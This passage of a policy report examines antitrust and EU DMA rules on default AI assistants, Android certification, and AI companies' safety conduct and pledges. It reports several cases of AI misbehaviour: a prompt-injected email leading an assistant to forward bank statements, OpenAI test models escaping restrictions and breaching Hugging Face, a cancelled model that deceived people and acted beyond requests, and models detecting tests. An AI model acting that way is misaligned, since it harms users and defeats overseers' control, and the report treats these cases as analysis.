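The limit applies only to Google, so OpenAI or Perplexity could still offer a phone maker a three-year contract. Mehta expected Google's larger payments to give distributors a reason to stay with Google. The limit also may not cover Apple's multi-year deal for the model behind Siri, since Apple is the one paying. Contract length matters most for work that is useful to only one distributor, such as testing how Gemini behaves inside Samsung's apps.

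### The appeals and xAI's lawsuit

Both sides have appealed. In July 2026, the government plaintiffs asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and bar Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360 reported that the states argued Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

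Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it argued, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). If Google wins, the limits on its Gemini contracts would probably end, because they depend on that finding. If the plaintiffs win, Google might lose the right to pay for search defaults, but it is less clear that a ban would cover payments for Gemini.

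While the appeals are pending, the two sides are arguing in the trial court over how to carry out the judgment. Google says the enforcers' demands go beyond it, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

Elon Musk's companies X Corp and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) challenged an assistant deal directly in 2025 by suing Apple over ChatGPT's place in Siri. They accused Apple of conspiring to monopolise the markets for smartphones and chatbots, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). Constantin reported that they sought billions of dollars and that OpenAI called the case part of a pattern of harassment by Musk.

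Musk's companies have since dropped their claims against Apple but not those against OpenAI. The court refused to let OpenAI see the confidential settlement because it found the terms irrelevant to the remaining claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. With Apple out of the case, the court is unlikely to decide whether a phone maker may reject an assistant on safety grounds.

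### What Google must open on Android

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a European Union law that regulates "gatekeepers", large platforms that other companies rely on to reach customers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give rivals free access to the operating system features that its own services use. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission issued two binding decisions telling Google how to comply with the DMA, according to its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). One requires Google to open 11 Android features to rival AI services. The other requires it to share search data with other search engines, including chatbots that offer search, from January 2027.

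The table describes the 11 features. For five of them, Google may admit only assistants certified for privacy, security and device integrity.

| What a rival assistant must be able to do | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|
| Open when the user holds down the home button | No |
| Open when the user says its wake word, even with the screen off | No |
| Search data that other apps store on the phone | Yes |
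| Offer suggestions based on what the user is doing | Yes |
| Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Carry out tasks that other apps make available, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Operate other apps in the background by imitating the user | Yes |
| Change phone settings | Yes |
| Use the AI models built into Android | No |
| Run its own AI models on the phone | No |
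| Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Google must publish draft certification rules by February 1, 2027, and begin taking applications by May 1. It then has four weeks to assess each application. Google must give rivals access to the features by August 1, 2027, but it has another year to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once.

The European Commission says Google may not reserve these features for the default assistant, so an assistant that users install themselves will also be able to read the screen and order food. Phone makers can still sell the default position, but it should become less valuable. An AI company that misses a contract because it spent longer on testing would then lose less, though it would still lose the users who never change their settings.

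The Commission could go further by regulating assistants themselves. The DMA lists virtual assistants among the ten kinds of service it can cover, but the Commission has never designated one. Designation would matter because the law requires a choice screen only for a gatekeeper's designated services. European broadcasters asked the Commission in March 2026 to designate assistants including Siri, according to Constantin. In April, the Commission reviewed the law, found it "well-suited" to AI and saw no need to amend it.

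Google has challenged the Android decision in court. A challenge doesn't suspend a Commission decision unless a judge orders it, so Google has to keep preparing for the 2027 deadlines.

### Apple's decision to withhold the new Siri

Apple has chosen not to launch its new Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the European Union. Article 6(7) applies to Apple too, and in an earlier decision about iOS, the Commission said the article covers any feature available to Apple or used by it. If Apple gave Siri the power to read the screen and operate other apps, rivals could demand the same access, so keeping the new Siri out of the EU limits what they can demand.

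The decision hurts Apple because its European customers get a less useful phone. It is therefore better evidence of a real concern than a press release would be, but it doesn't show what the concern is. Apple would do the same if it feared for its users' privacy or wanted to avoid helping ChatGPT compete with Siri, and it might also do so if it wanted the Commission to soften its rules.

Withholding a product also differs from delaying it for testing. A delay counts as safety investment only if Apple uses the time to reduce harm, for instance by building safer ways for outside assistants to control apps.

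### The argument that open access is unsafe

Google and Apple argue that a useful assistant needs deep access to the phone, that this access puts security and privacy at risk, and that only the company that controls the operating system can manage the risk.

The Commission accepts that assistants need deep access, and its decision depends on that claim, because Gemini would have no unfair advantage if rivals could do without the features. But an assistant doesn't need every kind of access for every task. Letting an assistant open when the user holds a button exposes little by itself, whereas letting it operate a banking app could lead to serious damage. The decision reflects this difference by allowing certification for only some features, and users must consent before an assistant gets access.

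Deep access is risky. If an email contains hidden instructions to forward the user's bank statements, a badly protected assistant that reads it might obey. Gemini could make the same mistake, so the danger depends on how much access an assistant has and how well it is protected, whoever built it.

Opening the phone to rival assistants can still increase the total risk. If each assistant with deep access has an independent 1% chance of causing a serious leak in a year, someone who gives three of them access faces a risk of about 3%. The risk stays at 1% for someone who replaces Gemini with an equally safe rival, and falls for someone who switches to a safer one.

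The Commission's answer relies partly on users choosing assistants with better privacy and security. That is weak protection if people judge an assistant's privacy by how much they like using it, as they seem to have done with Bing. A user's consent also doesn't protect the friends and colleagues whose messages the assistant reads. The EU's data protection law and its Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, still apply and don't depend on users' judgement.

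The claim that only the platform owner can control the risk is the weakest part of the argument. Google has to build the permission system, because nobody else can change how Android works at that level, but others could decide which assistants deserve permission. Samsung, for example, has given Perplexity considerable access without owning the operating system. But that access covers only Samsung's own apps, and it began too recently to show that such arrangements are safe.

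The DMA lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of its system, as long as it justifies them. The Commission applied this provision in the Android decision, which lets Google set certification conditions if they are objective and treat companies equally, but doesn't let it add commercial ones. Both Google and independent bodies will certify assistants.

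Scott Morton, an economist, called the draft Android measures "substantive and well-targeted". She thinks Apple could set standards for outside companies, which implies that assistants can be dangerous but that the danger doesn't justify keeping all rivals out.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the final decision, argues that the Commission gave Google too much control. Google defines the certification criteria, approves the outside certifiers and chooses the body that hears appeals. It can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause users immediate harm. The five features that require certification are among the most valuable to a rival, because they let an assistant understand what the user is doing and act on it. Google therefore has a commercial reason to be strict about these features, and strictness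 is also easiest to defend for them.

Some of the criteria are hard to check. An assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" (the risks of software that acts on its own), and its developer must keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI. Google could use such vague language to reject a careful rival, and it could also approve a careless one because four weeks may be too short to find rare failures. Another criterion asks for "advanced reasoning capabilities", which has little to do with safety and could exclude a simple assistant that does a few things reliably.

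The draft rules would have made Google's monthly progress reports public. The final decision automatically publishes only the last report on each feature, so outsiders will find it harder to tell whether Google had a good reason to turn a rival away.

The Commission was much stricter with Apple in its earlier decision, which concerned connected devices made by other companies. It said that a gatekeeper couldn't decide which companies benefit from access, and that lawmakers had considered allowing security and data protection as justifications but had allowed only system integrity. *Keeping the Gate* finds the two decisions hard to reconcile. The more likely explanation, according to the paper, is that the Commission considers AI assistants riskier than connected devices. If so, the Commission has accepted part of the companies' argument, and Apple has some reason to be unsure which standard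 would apply to the new Siri.

On this evidence, the risks justify testing assistants before they get deep access, but they don't justify reserving that access for Gemini or Siri. The case for exclusion would be stronger if certified assistants caused many more leaks than the platform owners' own. Nobody can check that until certified assistants have been in use for some time.

### Whether safety counts in choosing a default

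The American judgment sets no safety requirement for a default assistant and gives no advantage to a safer one. It does set conditions for companies that want Google's search data. Under the definition that Mehta extended to AI companies, they must meet data security standards, accept regular audits and pose no risk to national security, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Europe's search data decision similarly lets Google check whether a recipient poses serious cybersecurity or data protection risks. These conditions protect the data but don't govern how an assistant answers dangerous questions.

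Europe's certification comes closer to an eligibility standard, but it only governs access to Android features, so a phone maker may set any assistant as the default, certified or not. An uncertified assistant could still be a poor choice if Google denied it the ability to act in other apps. An AI company that wants to sell a full-featured assistant to European phone makers will therefore have an indirect reason to get certified.

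A company seeking certification for its assistant will have little reason to do more than pass, as Bornstein and colleagues found for minimum standards in general. The certification also seems aimed mostly at protecting users and their phones. Google's power to suspend an assistant depends on harm to users, so Google might not be able to suspend one that helped criminals attack a hospital unless it also endangered the people using it. The process the European Commission describes is for third-party apps, so it gives Google no obvious new reason to make Gemini safer.

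Neither the American nor the European rules stop a phone maker from demanding more than the minimum on safety. Samsung could require a safety certificate before considering a bid, or give extra consideration to assistants that exceed the minimum. Every Android phone maker could rely on the same certificate, so requiring one would discourage fewer bidders than separate tests would.

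## AI companies' safety conduct and users' stated preferences

A phone maker that wanted to favour the safer of two assistants would first have to find out how much each AI company does to prevent harm. AI companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, so outsiders rely on staff numbers, published test results, release delays and ratings, all of which can change while safety investment stays the same.

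### What outsiders can measure

One of the few recent spending figures comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which reports that monitoring the company's models for dangerous behaviour uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. While models train or take tests with software tools, the system looks for data theft, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards.

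That figure is a fifth of the computing OpenAI monitors, not of its whole computing budget. At that rate, a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing and monitors $1 billion of it would spend $200 million on monitoring, or 2% of the budget. OpenAI didn't say what share of its computing it monitors, and the cost varies widely between types of work.

Staff numbers are harder to find and to interpret. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit in February 2026, but a few departures don't show how many people stayed or were hired. Job titles also may not show who works on safety. An engineer who stops an assistant from emailing the wrong person may belong to a product team, while someone on a safety team may work on making the assistant follow instructions, which also helps sell the product.

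Published test results can miss real dangers. Models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts. The report also describes a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests hardly changed. An AI company that made its assistant friendlier to please a phone maker's customers could therefore make it less safe without anyone noticing from its published scores.

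Seven experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) each got a C, and three companies failed. Ten of the indicators concern information sharing, so a careful company that discloses little can get a worse grade than one that publishes more. The institute also campaigns for binding safety rules, which gives it an interest in showing that voluntary efforts fall short. The grades are still useful for comparing companies because the same experts judged all nine.

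### How rivals affect companies' safety rules

Bengio and colleagues warn that companies investing heavily in safety may fall behind those that put speed first, for instance by losing market share while they run more tests. They also find that companies have less reason to prevent harm that falls on third parties or is hard to trace. Both points agree with the race models, but they don't estimate how much safety work competition has prevented.

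Companies' safety frameworks are more direct evidence. A framework describes which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Some frameworks explicitly allow a company to respond to its rivals.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the case in which another company releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can confirm that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements in the same area, but only if:

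- it judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other company's, and it shares information to support that claim.

The clause is defensible, because OpenAI's refusals protect fewer people if anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's model. But it also lets the least careful company influence how careful OpenAI has to be. Suppose OpenAI's model refuses 99% of such requests and a rival's equally capable model refuses 50%. If OpenAI judged that the overall risk would hardly change, it could let its own rate fall to 90%, which is still well above the rival's. OpenAI evidently saw this danger, since the framework presents the third condition as a way to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

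OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise this framework, but it was still using it to classify models in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked the revision to OpenAI's Astra model, which was approaching the framework's highest level of cyber risk. The new version could keep, change or drop the clause about rivals.

Other companies have made their promises conditional too. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Sabina Nong, who led evidence-gathering for the Index, said that Anthropic had once promised to pause on its own if its models crossed certain safety thresholds, but that under its newest policy it will consider such a pause only if its competitors pause too. Krishan reported that OpenAI had attached similar conditions and that Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped their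 pledges entirely. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

A conditional promise can be sensible if rivals can see one another's progress and slow down together. However, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that companies' calls for a joint pause didn't specify what would trigger it or who would decide when the trigger had been met. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said people inside the companies "feel really trapped in this race".

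Weaker promises also don't prove lower spending, since a company could hire more safety researchers in the same month it drops a pledge to pause. These rules have little to do with phones. OpenAI's clause covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it depends on a rival releasing a dangerous model, so losing a phone maker's contract wouldn't trigger it.

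### When OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 is some of the best evidence that a leading AI company will accept delay for safety. During internal tests of hacking ability, its models had escaped their restrictions and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was also finding signs that Astra might be capable of serious cyberattacks. In response, it paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it was preparing to release, and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. It said stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

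In late September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. In tests, the model deceived people too often and went beyond what they had asked it to do without checking back, according to Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at completing tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. An assistant needs this ability to run a phone's apps, so the cancelled model probably had considerable commercial value.

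In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month.

These decisions are evidence that competition doesn't always make companies release as soon as they can. But the cancellation hurt OpenAI less than it would have hurt a company with an older model on the market or a phone maker's deadline to meet. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models, Sol and Luna, a week before the cancellation, so its customers had new products to use and waited only about a month longer for the next improvement.

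GPT-6.1 was cancelled for faults that users could also notice. An assistant that opens apps without permission is both dangerous and a bad product, so a phone maker would have good reason to reject it. A company interested only in profit might have cancelled it too. Holding back a model that served its users perfectly but also helped criminals would be stronger evidence of concern for third parties.

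Astra comes closer to that case. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, classified it as the company's first model with a critical level of cyber capability, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. OpenAI added safeguards against misuse before releasing it. OpenAI's own models had just broken into another company's systems, so the company may have acted out of concern for strangers or fear of legal trouble or of losing business customers.

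Governments can cause delays too. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government had asked for time to assess it, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two of its models over national security concerns. Counting these delays as voluntary safety investment would give the companies too much credit.

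Too little earlier investment can even cause a delay. If OpenAI had isolated its test systems better, it might have avoided both the break-in and the pause. Release delays are therefore a poor basis for ranking companies unless researchers know why each one happened.

OpenAI has since asked for rules that would also bind its rivals. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, OpenAI praised competition for driving progress and giving people choice, but proposed shared safety standards. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of that post, OpenAI said that its pause had hurt it competitively and that a company holding back alone could fall behind. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asks governments for measures that "shift incentives" so that companies can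 slow down together.

This fits the earlier auction example, in which a lab might accept a safety rule that also bound its rival. OpenAI would gain from such rules whether or not its account of the pressure is accurate, so its statements are weaker evidence than its cancelled release.

### Companies that sell to consumers and to businesses

If competition for placement changes how companies treat safety, those that depend on consumers might behave differently from those that sell mainly to businesses. The table gives the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades for six companies and roughly describes how each reaches its users. Scores run from 0 to 4.3.

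| Company | Main routes to users | Overall grade and score | Current harms | Existential safety | Overall grade in winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mainly businesses | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Its own app, and businesses | C (2.28) | C | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Google's products, and paid placement | C (2.01) | C | D | C |
| Meta | Its own social apps | D+ (1.32) | D- | F | D |
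| xAI | Its own app and social network | F (0.65) | F | F | D |
| Mistral | Mainly businesses | F (0.33) | F | F | Not graded |

The overall grades show no clear pattern. The two companies that sell mainly to businesses came first and last. Their average score is 1.50, compared with 1.57 for the other four.

The grades for different kinds of harm don't show an effect of default placement either. If placement made companies concentrate on failures that users notice, Google should do especially well on current harms compared with existential safety, which concerns catastrophes and loss of human control. Google's grade is three steps higher for current harms than for existential safety, but Anthropic's gap is four steps. The comparison is rough because current harms can also affect people who never use the product.

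Changes over time might be more informative, since they compare a company with itself. Google's overall grade was a C both before and after Apple announced in January 2026 that it had chosen Gemini for Siri, while OpenAI's fell from C+ to C over the same period. But the grades of Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek also fell, and none of them had lost a place in Siri. The July grades came out before OpenAI's pause and cancellation. Half a year and one letter grade are too little evidence to show the effect of a single contract.

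Several other differences between the companies prevent a fair test:

- **Money and experience.** The three highest-ranked companies are rich and have worked on AI for years. Tegmark declined to guess whether that explained their lead or whether being American did.
- **Open models.** The four highest-ranked companies keep their models closed, while most of the others let people download theirs. A company can't monitor or withdraw a copy that runs on someone else's computer.
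- **Leaders' beliefs.** Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract in February 2026 because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its models. A company willing to do that might spend heavily on safety whoever its customers were. The Index's reviewers nevertheless criticised its military work.
- **Customers' demands.** A bank that buys an assistant for its staff can test it and write security terms into the contract. Selling to businesses could therefore make a company more careful, or careful companies could find it easier to win business customers.
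- **Capability.** A company with more powerful models has more dangers to prevent, and so more safety work to show the graders.

The categories also overlap, since Google sells AI to businesses and people use Anthropic's Claude at home. Perplexity depends more on phone makers than any company in the table, but the Index doesn't grade it. A better test would follow many companies for several years and compare their safety work before and after they won or lost placement. There have been too few assistant contracts for that so far.

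### What people say they want and what they choose

Surveys find strong support for AI safety. Gallup reported in 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development. However, the question was about government policy, not whether respondents would pay more or accept a less capable assistant in exchange for safety.

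Experiments on privacy show how much people's choices can differ from their stated preferences. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave shoppers at a mall either a $10 gift card that kept their purchases anonymous or a $12 card that linked purchases to their names, and let them swap. About half of those given the anonymous card kept it, but only about one in ten of those given the $12 card gave up $2 to become anonymous.

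The shoppers' apparent demand for privacy therefore depended heavily on which card they had first. A default assistant could have a similar effect. People might refuse to trade a careful assistant for a slightly better one if they began with it, but not make a small sacrifice to leave a careless one they began with. In that case, the phone maker's choice of default would partly determine how much its customers seemed to value safety.

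Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker (2017) studied students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *The Digital Privacy Paradox*. Students who said they cared about privacy were still willing to give away their friends' email addresses in exchange for free pizza. Small differences in how easily students could reach each digital wallet also affected which one they chose, often against their stated privacy preferences.

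The friends in the pizza experiment resemble third parties to an assistant deal, because someone else decided what happened to their data. If people will trade a friend's address for a pizza, few will probably accept a less useful assistant to protect strangers from misuse.

Both experiments involved small stakes, though, and neither tested an AI assistant. Someone who doesn't mind sharing an email address may care a great deal about a leaked inbox. People may also give up privacy because they think companies will get their data anyway, in which case their choices understate how much they would value effective protection.

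Demand for a protective product can also be low because people don't know about its protections. For example, DuckDuckGo's share may be small partly because many people never learned it was more private.

The most useful experiment on assistants would copy the one in which researchers secretly made Bing's results worse. Researchers could randomly give people one of two assistants that were equally fast and capable but differed in how often they made harmful mistakes, with simulated accounts to prevent real harm. They could then tell half the participants about the difference and record who switched. Comparing informed and uninformed participants would show whether people stay with a less safe assistant because they don't know about the danger or because they don't mind it. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

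### Why concern may not reach the phone maker

Even users who sincerely want a safer assistant may have little effect on which one a phone maker installs. They would have to know which assistant is safer, care enough to buy a different phone, and do so in large enough numbers for the phone maker to notice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a phone maker has 100 million customers and 70% of them worry about AI safety. If one in ten of those worried customers can tell which assistant is safer, that leaves 7 million people. If 2% of them would change phone brands over it, the phone maker would lose 140,000 customers by choosing the less safe assistant. At $100 profit per customer, it would lose $14 million. A less careful AI company could more than cover that loss by paying the phone maker 15 cents more per phone.

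A phone maker may not know whether customers left because of the assistant's safety or because they wanted a better camera. It therefore has to guess how many sales a safer assistant would bring, while it knows exactly how much it is paid for placement.

If a leak made the news and half of the worried customers learned which assistant was responsible, the same 2% would amount to 700,000 people and a $70 million loss. The phone maker would then need 70 cents more per phone to make up for it. Concern about safety is therefore more likely to affect placement after a scandal, or when the phone maker expects one.

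Large-scale misuse is different because switching assistants does almost nothing to protect the person who switches. Someone who fears that criminals will use AI to attack hospitals is no safer after replacing Gemini with Claude, since the criminals can still use any assistant. It makes more sense for that person to support regulation than to switch. The Gallup result may therefore be consistent with people's everyday choices, since voters can want strict rules for every AI company and still keep the assistant that came with their phone.

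### No documented safety decision for the sake of a default

No public study or company document appears to show that an AI company changed a safety decision to win or keep default assistant placement. OpenAI said it cancelled GPT-6.1 because of the model's behaviour and didn't mention phone makers. Its framework provides for responses to other developers' dangerous models, and the Index doesn't measure default placement.

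The closest evidence from the assistant deals is Apple's privacy conditions and OpenAI's worry about losing its early chance with Apple's users. Neither shows that a contract led a company to run more or fewer safety tests.

Internal records could settle whether competition for default placement changes how AI companies test for safety. A launch plan might show that a company shortened its tests to meet a phone maker's deadline, or a contract might show that it ran extra tests because the phone maker required them. AI companies have little reason to publish such documents. Google's internal study of the effects of worse search results became public only because the government sued the company.
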